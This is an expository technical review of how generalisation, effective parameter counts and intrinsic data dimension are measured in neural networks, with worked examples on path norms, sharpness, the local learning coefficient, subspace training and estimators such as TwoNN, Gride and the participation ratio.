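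### Removing rescalings is not enough

The path norm doesn't change when layers are rescaled, and it did fairly well in the 2019 test. But Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that it could change enormously while test error hardly changed. They trained a ResNet on small pictures of clothing with two standard training algorithms, SGD with momentum and Adam. At the same learning rate, the path norm was around 100,000 with SGD on the smallest training sets and around 0.1 with Adam. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it to between 100,000 and a million.

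The path norm also kept changing after the network had classified every training example correctly. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it rose about a hundredfold during training, and part of that rise came after this point.

The training algorithm affects which function the network learns, which can be a reason for a measure to respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree that it should, but only where the test error or the predictions change too. They want anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it responds to changes in the training algorithm.

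A measure can be stable and still fail to predict how well a network generalises. The number of parameters easily passes the stability test because training doesn't change it. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was also fairly stable, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are much harder to learn.

Another bound did track the difficulty of the data. It depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels, so it concerns the functions a network can compute instead of particular weights. However, Zhang and Louis estimate it with an approximation that ignores how the network was trained, so their estimate can't explain why networks trained with one method generalise better than those trained with another.

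### Two numbers instead of one

In a June 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues asked whether the mistake was to combine sharpness and complexity into one number. Jiang and colleagues had combined them with fixed formulas and found that leaving out the norm made little difference. Cheng and colleagues kept the two values separate and paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, giving sixteen pairs.

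All four sharpness measures are adaptive. Two measure the curvature at the minimum, one by its trace and the other by its largest value. The other two measure the rise in loss after a sizeable perturbation. In the main results for the trace version, this perturbation adds random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The complexity measures are the parameter norm, the path norm, the spectral norm product and a new "function norm". The function norm is the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average output. It is the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

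If one of two networks is lower on both sharpness and complexity, it should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap, so random guessing would give a rate of 50%. The table shows this rate for the trace version of sharpness. Some of the networks lack normalisation layers, which keep the activity inside a network within a standard range.

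| Networks | Parameter norm, curvature | Parameter norm, large perturbation | Function norm, curvature | Function norm, large perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without normalisation, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Image transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
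| Image transformer without normalisation, AdamW | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| WideResNet without normalisation, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four CIFAR-10 groups pooled, SGD | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The size of the perturbation often mattered much more than whether the measure used the trace or the largest curvature. For VGG13 without normalisation, the parameter norm paired with either kind of curvature did worse than guessing, with error rates of 61% and 59%. With large perturbations, the error rates fell to 3.0% and 5.6%. Sharpness therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, and a sharpness value means little without it. But larger perturbations didn't always help. For the transformer without normalisation, they raised the error rate with the parameter norm from 24.5% to 39.5%.

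The function norm was more reliable than the parameter norm, especially when networks of different designs were pooled. With large perturbations, the contradiction rates in the pooled set were 2.1% for the function norm and 29.9% for the parameter norm. This fits the rescaling objection, since networks of different designs may distribute the same function's scale very differently across their weights.

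These rates are low partly because the method leaves out some comparisons. When one network is sharper and the other more complex, the two measures disagree, so the method makes no prediction and the case isn't counted. Suppose two measures each rank 80% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent. They agree in 68% of cases, and only 5.9% of those rankings are wrong, compared with 20% for either measure alone. The other 32% of cases get no ranking.

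Linear regression avoids this problem because it uses every network, and adding the second number still improves the fit. For VGG13 with normalisation, large-perturbation sharpness alone explained 82% of the variance in the generalisation gap, the function norm alone explained 30%, and the two together explained 97%. The gain looks too large to come only from adding a variable, but the regression used just 34 networks, and Cheng and colleagues did not test the fit on new ones.

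The function norm may also have an advantage because Cheng and colleagues define the gap as the difference in loss between test and training data, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the difference in classification errors. If a network favours a wrong class over the right one by 5 units, the usual loss on that image is about 5. Doubling all the outputs raises the loss to about 10, although the network makes the same mistake. Larger outputs can therefore increase both the function norm and the gap without making the network less accurate.

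The study also covers a narrow range of networks. All of them classified small images, and within each group they differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, settings that Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect produce a single trend. The pooled results are better evidence because the networks also differed in design, training algorithm and sometimes data set. In the pool with two training algorithms, the function norm with large perturbations had a contradiction rate of 6.6%, but the two numbers accounted for only 32% of the variance in a linear fit.

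The measures do not explain how well the WideResNet without normalisation generalises. None of the sixteen pairs of measures had a contradiction rate below 27.7% or accounted for more than 40% of the variance, and the best single measure, the function norm, ranked 29.1% of cases wrongly. With normalisation, the same design gave contradiction rates as low as 1.5%. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether better measures of sharpness and complexity would explain the unnormalised network's generalisation or whether it depends on a third factor.

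## How many of its parameters does a trained network effectively use?

Suppose a network outputs (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀) × x. It has 1,000 weights, but only their sum affects the output, so data can determine only that sum. An effective parameter count estimates how many independent directions in weight space the data determine, and for this network it should be 1.

Researchers estimate the number of parameters a trained network effectively uses from the curvature of the loss, from the volume of weights that give a low loss, or from the smallest number of adjustable values that is enough for training. All three methods give about 1 for this network. They disagree when the data constrain some directions in parameter space only weakly, because the count then depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses for including a direction.

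### Counting the curved directions

At a minimum of the training loss, the curvature in each direction shows how firmly the data fix the weights in that direction. The curvatures in the principal directions are the eigenvalues λ of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Effective dimensionality counts each large eigenvalue as nearly 1 and each small one as nearly 0:

effective dimensionality = sum of λ / (λ + a)

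The constant a is the cut-off, and an eigenvalue equal to a counts as one half. A network with three weights might have eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01.

| Cut-off a | λ = 100 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.9 |

The same network has about one, two or three effective parameters, depending on the cut-off a. When David MacKay applied the formula to neural networks in 1992, he used a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior, a spread of plausible weights chosen before seeing the data. In this approach, a is 1 divided by the prior's variance, and a direction counts if the data narrow it down more than the prior did. Without a prior, there is no such reason to prefer one cut-off to another. Using the total loss over 10,000 examples instead of the average also changes the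 count, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by 10,000. At a = 10, the count rises from 1.0 to 2.9.

*A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) instead ties the cut-off to the number of examples, n. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the curvature matrix, and rescales the eigenvalues to average 1. Roughly, only eigenvalues above 2π/n count. The three eigenvalues above would become 2.97, 0.0297 and 0.000297, so one would count with 100 examples, two with 1,000 and all three with 100,000. The cut-off is no longer an arbitrary choice, but the count now depends on the size of the data set as well as on the network.

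In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) tested whether moving the weights along flat directions changes a network's predictions. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points arranged in spirals. When they moved the weights along the 500 flattest directions by half the length of the whole weight vector, every point kept its predicted label. Moving the weights about a hundredth as far along the three most curved directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

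Effective dimensionality has also been tested on double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get wider. The parameter count can't follow this pattern because it only rises with width. Among ResNets of different widths that had nearly fitted their training images, effective dimensionality had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss.

That is a strong result, but the logarithm of the path norm did equally well, at 0.94. In a second set of networks, which varied in depth as well as width, the log path norm did better, at 0.98 against 0.93 for effective dimensionality. Maddox and colleagues still prefer effective dimensionality because the log path norm is sensitive to the details of the experiment and doesn't explain why a network generalises. However, they computed only 100 eigenvalues for each ResNet, so their count could not go above 100. They also compared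 only networks parameterised in the same way, since rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalues, just as it changes sharpness.

### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

A count based on curvature misses some directions that the data constrain. If the loss rises as w⁴, for example, its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the direction adds nothing to the count at any cut-off. The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such cases. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapted the theory's central quantity to individual trained networks.

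Take all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks towards zero, their volume shrinks as

volume ≈ constant × ε^(local learning coefficient)

sometimes with an extra factor that depends on the logarithm of ε. The coefficient is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

| Loss | How the low-loss area shrinks | Coefficient |
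|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of radius √ε, so as ε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | a strip of width 2√ε, so as ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | ε^(1/2) in one direction and ε^(1/4) in the other | 3/4 |

A weight with ordinary curvature adds 1/2, so twice the coefficient serves as an effective parameter count. The last loss has 1.5 effective parameters.

Lau and colleagues proved that any smooth, reversible change of the weights leaves the coefficient unchanged. For example, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has a coefficient of 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the curvature differs fiftyfold. This invariance is an advantage over sharpness, but it holds only in the limit as ε approaches zero. At any particular ε, rescaling the weights changes the volume.

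Even a very small term in the loss can change the limit. Adding δw₂², with δ small and positive, to the last loss in the table gives w₁² + w₂⁴ + δw₂². Very close to the minimum, the new term outweighs w₂⁴, and the loss is approximately quadratic in both directions. The changeover comes when ε is about δ², which is 0.0001 for δ = 0.01.

| Tolerance ε | Area of low-loss weights | Exponent from this row and the one above |
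|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | |
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.76 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00258 | 0.81 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000313 | 0.96 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000000314 | 1.00 |

The coefficient is 3/4 if δ is exactly zero and 1 if δ is even slightly above zero, so two networks that no experiment could tell apart can have different coefficients. Similarly, the Koch curve that stops after three rounds has an exponent of 1 in the limit but 1.26 at every ruler length of interest. An experiment can measure the exponent only over a range of tolerances.

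The coefficient also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening the neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it, because a region's coefficient is the smallest one at any point in it. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the coefficient around the point (0, 1) is 1/2 for any radius below 1. A larger radius includes points where w₂ is zero, and the coefficient drops to 1/4.

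### Which tolerance does the estimator use?

No one can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient with a random walk that starts at the trained weights. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. In the long run, the walk should visit weights with a probability proportional to

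exp(−nβ × loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples, β is the inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the pull, known as localisation. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at the trained weights)

If γ is negligible, each weight with ordinary curvature adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss and therefore the correct 1/2 to the estimate. A weight along which the loss rises as w⁴ adds 1/4 to the estimate.

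The average excess loss on the walk is the coefficient divided by nβ, so a hotter walk, with a smaller nβ, reaches higher up the sides of the basin and misses fine detail at the bottom. For the loss with δ = 0.01, a perfect walk would estimate the coefficient as 0.76 at nβ = 30 and 0.99 at nβ = 1,000,000. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, credit Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet with a proof that temperature acts as a "resolution dial" on the loss.

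Localisation acts as a second cut-off. If the loss is quadratic, the walk can be solved exactly, and twice the estimate equals

sum of λ / (λ + γ/(nβ))

This is effective dimensionality with a = γ/(nβ). In this case, the practical estimator of one measure computes half of the other, although the two look unrelated in theory. The table shows the results of applying two published settings to the network with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, ignoring sampling errors. By definition, the network has three effective parameters.

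| Settings | γ | nβ | Implied cut-off a | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, image networks | 1 | about 4,600 | 0.0002 | 3.0 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, language models | 300 | 30 | 10 | 1.0 |

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n, the value the theory supports, and I took n to be the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates that way for language models. Their estimates have very coarse resolution. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss on the walk was 3.3 above the trained model's. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 in the same units.

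The walk can also fail for purely numerical reasons. If its steps are too small, it doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or the walk diverges. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects to the "ad-hoc" localisation and the long walks, and instead estimates the volume at a chosen tolerance from a few samples. This makes the resolution explicit, but the volume, unlike the exponent, can change under rescaling.

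Mathematicians have derived the true coefficients for deep linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely matched the true values. Nobody knows the true coefficients of the networks people use in practice, so no comparable check exists for them.

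### Does the coefficient track anything useful?

Lau and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero. As with sharpness, the three results may reflect a single trend, because all three settings affect the noise in training.

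Urdshals and colleagues compared the coefficient with compressibility, reasoning that a network using few of its parameters should tolerate crude rounding. They took many checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded each checkpoint's weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher coefficients needed more levels. Within each model, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 over a selected range of checkpoints.

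The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves, as the paper acknowledges, so any quantity that rises steadily through training might have fitted well. Comparing checkpoints from different runs at the same step would be a better test.

The size of the estimates is a further problem. The paper's theory gives the number of bits needed per weight, to a first approximation, as

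bits per weight = (coefficient / number of weights) × log₂(1/ε)

The estimates are in the hundreds for every model size. With a coefficient of 300, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight, whereas distinguishing even two levels takes 1 bit. The formula is meant for tolerances smaller than 0.5, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. The formula also makes the number of bits proportional to the coefficient. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported straight lines are for the number of levels itself.

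Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, less compressible checkpoints mostly had higher coefficients, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model. The results of removing attention heads (components that move information between tokens) were too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

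Another use of the coefficient is to divide training into stages. In Bayesian learning, the theory predicts that the preferred solution minimises, to a first approximation,

n × loss + coefficient × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 100. With n training examples, the complex solution lowers the total loss by 0.01n but raises the complexity penalty by 90 × ln n. The preference switches abruptly to the complex solution at about 104,000 examples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses this trade-off to explain why training examples could matter more at some stages of learning than at others. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and predicts that models move in stages from simple,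 low-reward strategies to complex, higher-reward ones.

Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so the evidence for stages is empirical. Lau and colleagues cite work in which changes in the estimated coefficient marked the stages by which small language models learned to use examples in their prompts. In a toy network, the loss fell in steps while the coefficient rose in steps. These uses rely only on changes in the coefficient, so they can work even if the estimate is far too low, provided the error stays about the same throughout the run.

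### Training in a random subspace

The most direct method is to train the network with fewer adjustable numbers and see whether training still succeeds. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) hold the starting weights fixed and adjust only d new numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights. The smallest d for which training succeeds is the subspace training dimension.

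In three dimensions, a random line will nearly always cross a given plane but miss a given line. Similarly, if 1,000 weights must satisfy ten independent linear equations, the solutions form a 990-dimensional set, and a random subspace needs ten dimensions to meet it. The method gave the correct answer on a toy problem whose true dimension was 10.

By convention, training counts as successful if it reaches 90% of the full network's performance. On the toy problem, Li and colleagues got the same dimension whether they required 90% or 100%. On real tasks, performance tends to improve gradually as d grows, so a higher threshold gives a higher dimension.

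Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta reported the best-known result in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They further trained RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adjusting only 200 numbers gave 90% of the performance of adjusting all the weights.

Reaching 90% of the fully trained score means less when a trivial method already scores well. Suppose full training gets 90% of the answers right and always giving the more common answer gets 68%. The threshold is then 81% (90% of 90%), so a model can pass with 13 of the 22 points that training adds. The figure of 200 dimensions also measures only how much RoBERTa had to change for one task, not how many parameters it uses, since all its original weights remained in place. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that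 larger models tended to need fewer dimensions after the same number of training updates, which makes sense if they already contain more of what the task requires.

The measured dimension also depends on training time. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to solve physical equations reached the full network's loss in a subspace of only ten dimensions. The researchers tried only five subspace sizes, and they allowed 20,000 passes over the data because training in a small subspace is slow. With a shorter limit, the measured dimension would probably have been higher.

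*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the true dimension from the one found by training. A random subspace may contain a solution that the training algorithm misses, so the measured dimension depends on settings such as the learning rate. It also depends on how close the loss must be to the full network's to count as success. The paper also compared random subspaces with pruning, which removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest. The pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer parameters, so the subspace dimension isn't the smallest number of parameters needed.

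### Comparisons within and between networks

Effective parameter counts are easiest to compare within one training run, because the design, the data and the estimator's settings can all stay the same. Urdshals and colleagues use the coefficient only for such comparisons, on the hypothesis that any bias from the temperature then affects all checkpoints alike. It may not, because if the weights grow during training, the same γ confines the walk to a smaller region relative to their size. The Pythia experiments showed a sign of this problem. When the researchers added noise in proportion to each weight, checkpoints with higher coefficients were mostly more fragile, as expected. When they added noise of a fixed size, the relationship was irregular, probably because the size of the weights had changed.

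Comparisons between runs can also work if only one setting differs, as in the ResNet experiments. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only models with a "shared context", and they used the same sampling settings for every network in a set. Maddox and colleagues' results suggest that effective dimensionality can rank networks of different widths and depths, at least when the networks belong to one family and fit the training data.

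Comparisons across model sizes are much less reliable. For the Pythia models, the walk's step size was over 300 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest, and the walk took half as many steps for models with at least a billion parameters. A difference between two models' coefficients could come from these settings. The deep linear networks also needed different settings for different sizes, but researchers could check those estimates against the true values.

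Across different designs, even a perfect estimate could mislead, because the coefficient depends on how a design turns weights into functions. Lau and colleagues show this with a network that has one weight, w, between 0 and 1, and outputs

w⁸ × (a simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (a random lookup table)

At w = 1 the output is the simple function, and the coefficient is 1/2 because small changes to w noticeably change the output. The lookup table, which is the output at w = 0, is far more complicated, but its coefficient is only 1/16 because w⁸ barely changes when w is near 0.

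## Why does the estimated dimension of data depend on the resolution?

While effective parameter counts describe a network's weights, intrinsic dimension describes a set of data, such as a collection of images or the representations that a layer computes from them. A photograph with a million pixels is a point with a million coordinates. But if a camera circles a statue and takes a photograph at every angle, the angle alone locates each photograph in the set, so the set's intrinsic dimension is 1.

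Analysts estimate this dimension by counting neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many other points if the data lie along a line, four times as many if they fill a plane and eight times as many if they fill a room. In general,

number of neighbours within radius r ≈ constant × r^d

and the exponent d is the intrinsic dimension. Strictly, d is the exponent in the limit as r shrinks to zero. No finite data set reaches that limit, so every estimate comes from some range of radii.

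Suppose many points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each coordinate. The table shows how much the number of pairs of points less than r apart grows when r doubles.

| Radius doubled | Growth in close pairs | Exponent d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 3.99 times | 2.00 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 3.41 times | 1.77 |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | 2.25 times | 1.17 |
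| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2.02 times | 1.01 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.07 times | 1.05 |
| 1 to 2 | 2.9 times | 1.5 |
| 4 to 8 | none | 0 |

At radii well below 0.01, the noise scatters points in every direction, so the data look two-dimensional. At radii between the size of the noise and the size of the circle, they look one-dimensional, like a curve. The exponent rises again near 2, where the search reaches the far side of the circle. Beyond that there are no more points to find, so the exponent falls to zero, as it would for a single point.

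The strict definition gives 2 here, because the noise is part of the process that generates the data, but most people would want the answer 1. The data alone don't determine which answer is right. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a curve can be drawn through any finite set of points, which would make every data set one-dimensional. Limiting how sharply the curve may bend rules this out, but the analyst has to choose the limit. The survey concludes that only the source of the data has an intrinsic dimension.

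### Four estimators

Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced the correlation dimension in 1983. It is the measure that Du and Tanaka-Ishii applied to text. The analyst counts the pairs of points closer than each of two radii and computes

d = ln(pairs within r₂ / pairs within r₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

The exponents in the table come from this formula. Crowded regions contribute more pairs, so each exponent depends on how densely the points lie as well as on the shape they form.

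Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel's maximum likelihood estimator, from 2004, uses the distances T₁, T₂, … T_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours. If the neighbours fill the surrounding region evenly, the chance that one of them lies within half the distance T_k is (1/2)^d. The higher the dimension, the more the neighbours crowd towards the edge of the region. The most probable d is

d = (k − 1) / (sum of ln(T_k / T_j) for j from 1 to k − 1)

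If 100 neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, as they might along a line, the formula gives 1.02. If the distances are the square roots of these, as they might be in a plane, every logarithm is half as large, so the estimate doubles to 2.05. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates from all the points. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later showed that it is better to average the estimates' reciprocals and invert the result.

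TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. If their distances are r₁ and r₂, the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds m is m^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line, 1.41 in a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The maximum likelihood estimate is

d = number of points / (sum of ln(r₂ / r₁) over all points)

Using such close neighbours keeps the method local but makes it sensitive to noise. To estimate the dimension at larger distances, Facco and colleagues repeatedly discard half the points, which leaves the remaining points further from their nearest neighbours.

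Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, introduced a method called Gride that avoids throwing data away. It compares the distances to neighbour number k and neighbour number 2k, for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on. If μ is the ratio of the two distances, its probability density is

d × (μ^d − 1)^(k − 1) / (B(k, k) × μ^((2k − 1)d + 1))

where B(k, k) is a constant for each k. A computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. With k = 1 this is TwoNN. With a large k, the wider region holds twice as many points as the narrower one, so μ^d is close to 2 and d is close to ln 2 / ln μ.

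*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) compared TwoNN and Gride on 20,000 points along a noisy spiral. The estimate was 2 when neighbours were closer together than the noise, and 1 when they were more than ten times as far apart as the noise. In between, TwoNN still favoured 2 over 1 at about four times the noise, whereas Gride already favoured 1 at about three times. Distances to first neighbours vary a lot, so some pairs are close enough for the noise to dominate even when the average distance is well above it. This happens less with later neighbours because their distances vary less.

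### More data can change the answer

A nearest-neighbour method does not take a radius as input, but the number of points implicitly determines one. The next table gives the distance within which a point on the noisy circle has one neighbour on average, and the exponent at that distance.

| Number of points | Distance | Exponent there |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
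| 10,000 | 0.003 | 2.0 |

A researcher who collected 10,000 points instead of 30 from the same source would see TwoNN's estimate rise from about 1 to about 2. The extra data moves the estimate from the circle's dimension to the noise's, whereas more data normally brings an estimate closer to the answer one wants.

Estimates are easier to compare at equal resolution. Doimo uses the number of points divided by the average neighbour rank as a proxy for resolution. Four estimators gave similar results on images of the handwritten digit 1 when this ratio was the same, although reaching it took between 1,685 and 6,742 images, depending on the estimator. Some disagreements between published dimensions may come from differences in resolution more than from the choice of estimator.

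### Reading a plateau

Researchers usually plot the estimate against distance, look for a plateau where it hardly changes, and take the value there as the dimension. The noisy circle has two plateaus, one at dimension 2 for distances smaller than the noise and one at dimension 1 for distances from roughly 0.05 to 1. Choosing between them means deciding whether displacements of 0.01 are noise or signal, which depends on what the data are for.

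Estimates for real data are often less clear, as Doimo's examples show. For the handwritten 1s, the estimate climbs from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrink, with no plateau. Earlier studies had put the dimension between 8 and 11. A set of 698 pictures of a face has a known dimension of 3, because only the lighting and two angles of the head vary. Gride and TwoNN give about 3.5 at small distances and about 4 at larger ones.

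For 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, Gride gives a nearly constant estimate of 17.2 while the number of neighbours, which sets the resolution, changes about fourfold. The plateau is narrower than this suggests, because in 17 dimensions the number of neighbours grows as the 17th power of distance, so a fourfold change in neighbours corresponds to only about an 8% change in distance. The flat stretch also lies near the curve's maximum, where any smooth curve is nearly flat. By contrast, the circle's plateau at 1 covers more than a tenfold range of distances.

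A narrow error bar doesn't show that a plateau is real. On a two-dimensional data set, Gride with k = 256 gave 1.930 ± 0.001, which excludes the true value of 2. The interval covers only random variation and assumes that points are spread evenly within each neighbourhood, which is often false for large neighbourhoods. Doimo recommends checking whether the observed distance ratios follow the predicted distribution, which can at least expose a bad fit.

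If the estimated dimension has no plateau, a researcher should report the whole curve. If there is room for only one value, the researcher should also state the distance or neighbour rank, the number of points and the estimator. *The dimensionality of the Hopfield model* (2026) defines dimension as a function of distance. Its data are strings of N binary values, and the distance r between two strings is the number of places at which they differ. For independent values, these distances follow the same distribution as the number of heads in N coin tosses. For correlated values, the method replaces N in that distribution with a function d(r), which it fits to the observed distances.

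### Why high dimensions come out too low

Doimo also drew 32,000 points at random from cubes of known dimension. In two dimensions, Gride's estimates were 1.97 with the nearest neighbours and 1.98 with the 16th and 32nd nearest. In 50 dimensions, the estimates were 34 and 30.

The estimated dimension depends on the resolution mainly because nearly every point in a high-dimensional cube is close to a face. In a square with sides of length 1, 81% of the points are more than 0.05 from every edge, but in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, only 0.5% (0.9^50) are that far from every face. A point near a face has no neighbours on the far side of that face, so its neighbour count grows more slowly than r^50 as the neighbourhood's radius r increases, and the estimate is too low. A larger neighbourhood reaches more faces, which lowers the estimate further.

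When data has many dimensions, adding more points hardly shortens the distance between neighbours. Halving that distance takes four times as many points in a plane, but about a million billion times as many in 50 dimensions, where a thousandfold increase would shorten it by only 13%.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) found in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension, which matters for networks whose layers have thousands of coordinates. Researchers often therefore call their estimates lower bounds. This is valid only if noise is negligible, because noise can push an estimate above the dimension of the underlying shape, as it does on the circle.

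Another response is to calibrate the estimate against balls of known dimension. The DANCo method draws as many points from each ball as the data set contains, then picks the dimension whose neighbour distances and angles best match those in the data. This should work well when the data resemble a ball, but real data may have a very different shape. Binnie and colleagues found that the best settings for one benchmark data set often do not carry over to others.

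### The participation ratio

The participation ratio uses variances instead of neighbours. Principal component analysis, which earlier sections applied to benchmark scores, gives the variance λ of the data along each principal direction. The participation ratio is

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If K directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is K. Adding a weak direction barely changes it. For example, variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02, although the data occupy three dimensions. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares this ratio with the effective rank, which is based on entropy. The two are equal when all the nonzero variances are equal, and otherwise the effective rank is higher.

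The participation ratio measures how many straight directions the whole set spreads over. For the circle it is 2, with or without noise, because the points vary equally along both axes. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the ratio in effect replaces the data with an ellipsoid, so it can greatly overestimate the dimension of a curved set.

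The participation ratio can be far lower than the number of variables. If infinitely many independent directions have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it is only 2.5. The ratio also depends on units. Stretching a circle tenfold along one axis lowers its ratio from 2 to 1.02, although the resulting ellipse is still a one-dimensional curve.

Small samples bias the participation ratio downwards. Suppose the data vary independently in 1,000 directions, each with a variance of 1, and an analyst has 100 samples. The analyst can calculate the ratio from the samples' lengths and the dot products between them.

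- Each sample's squared length is about 1,000, so the numerator is about (100 × 1,000)², or 10 billion.
- The denominator adds up the squared products of all 10,000 ordered pairs of samples.
- The 100 pairs that match a sample with itself contribute about 1,000,000 each, or 100 million in total.
- The other 9,900 pairs contribute about 1,000 each, or 9.9 million.

Dividing 10 billion by 109.9 million gives about 91, when the true value is 1,000. Most of the denominator comes from samples paired with themselves, which contain no information about how different samples overlap. When the variances are equal,

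1 / estimate ≈ 1 / true value + 1 / number of samples

so 1,000 samples would give about 500 and 10,000 would give about 909.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) corrects this bias by leaving out the pairs that match a sample with itself. For two different samples in the example, the product of their squared lengths averages 1,000,000 and their squared dot product averages 1,000, so the corrected ratio is 1,000. The full method also allows for centring the data. When an experiment records only some of the neurons in a brain area, the method also leaves out the pairs that match a neuron with itself. A small bias remains because the method divides one estimate by another.

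Chun and colleagues correct for noise separately. When every response has been recorded twice, they take one factor of each product from the first recording and the other from the second, so noise that is independent between the two cancels on average. On simulated data with a true dimension of 50, their estimator recovered the right value over a wide range of sample sizes. On brain recordings from mice, macaques and people, where the true value is unknown, its estimates changed least as the researchers removed images or neurons.

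### From neighbourhoods to the whole data set

Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, connect the local and global approaches by computing the participation ratio within neighbourhoods. They calculate the ratio for the data within a radius r of each point, then average over all points. When r is large enough to include all the data, the result is the ordinary participation ratio.

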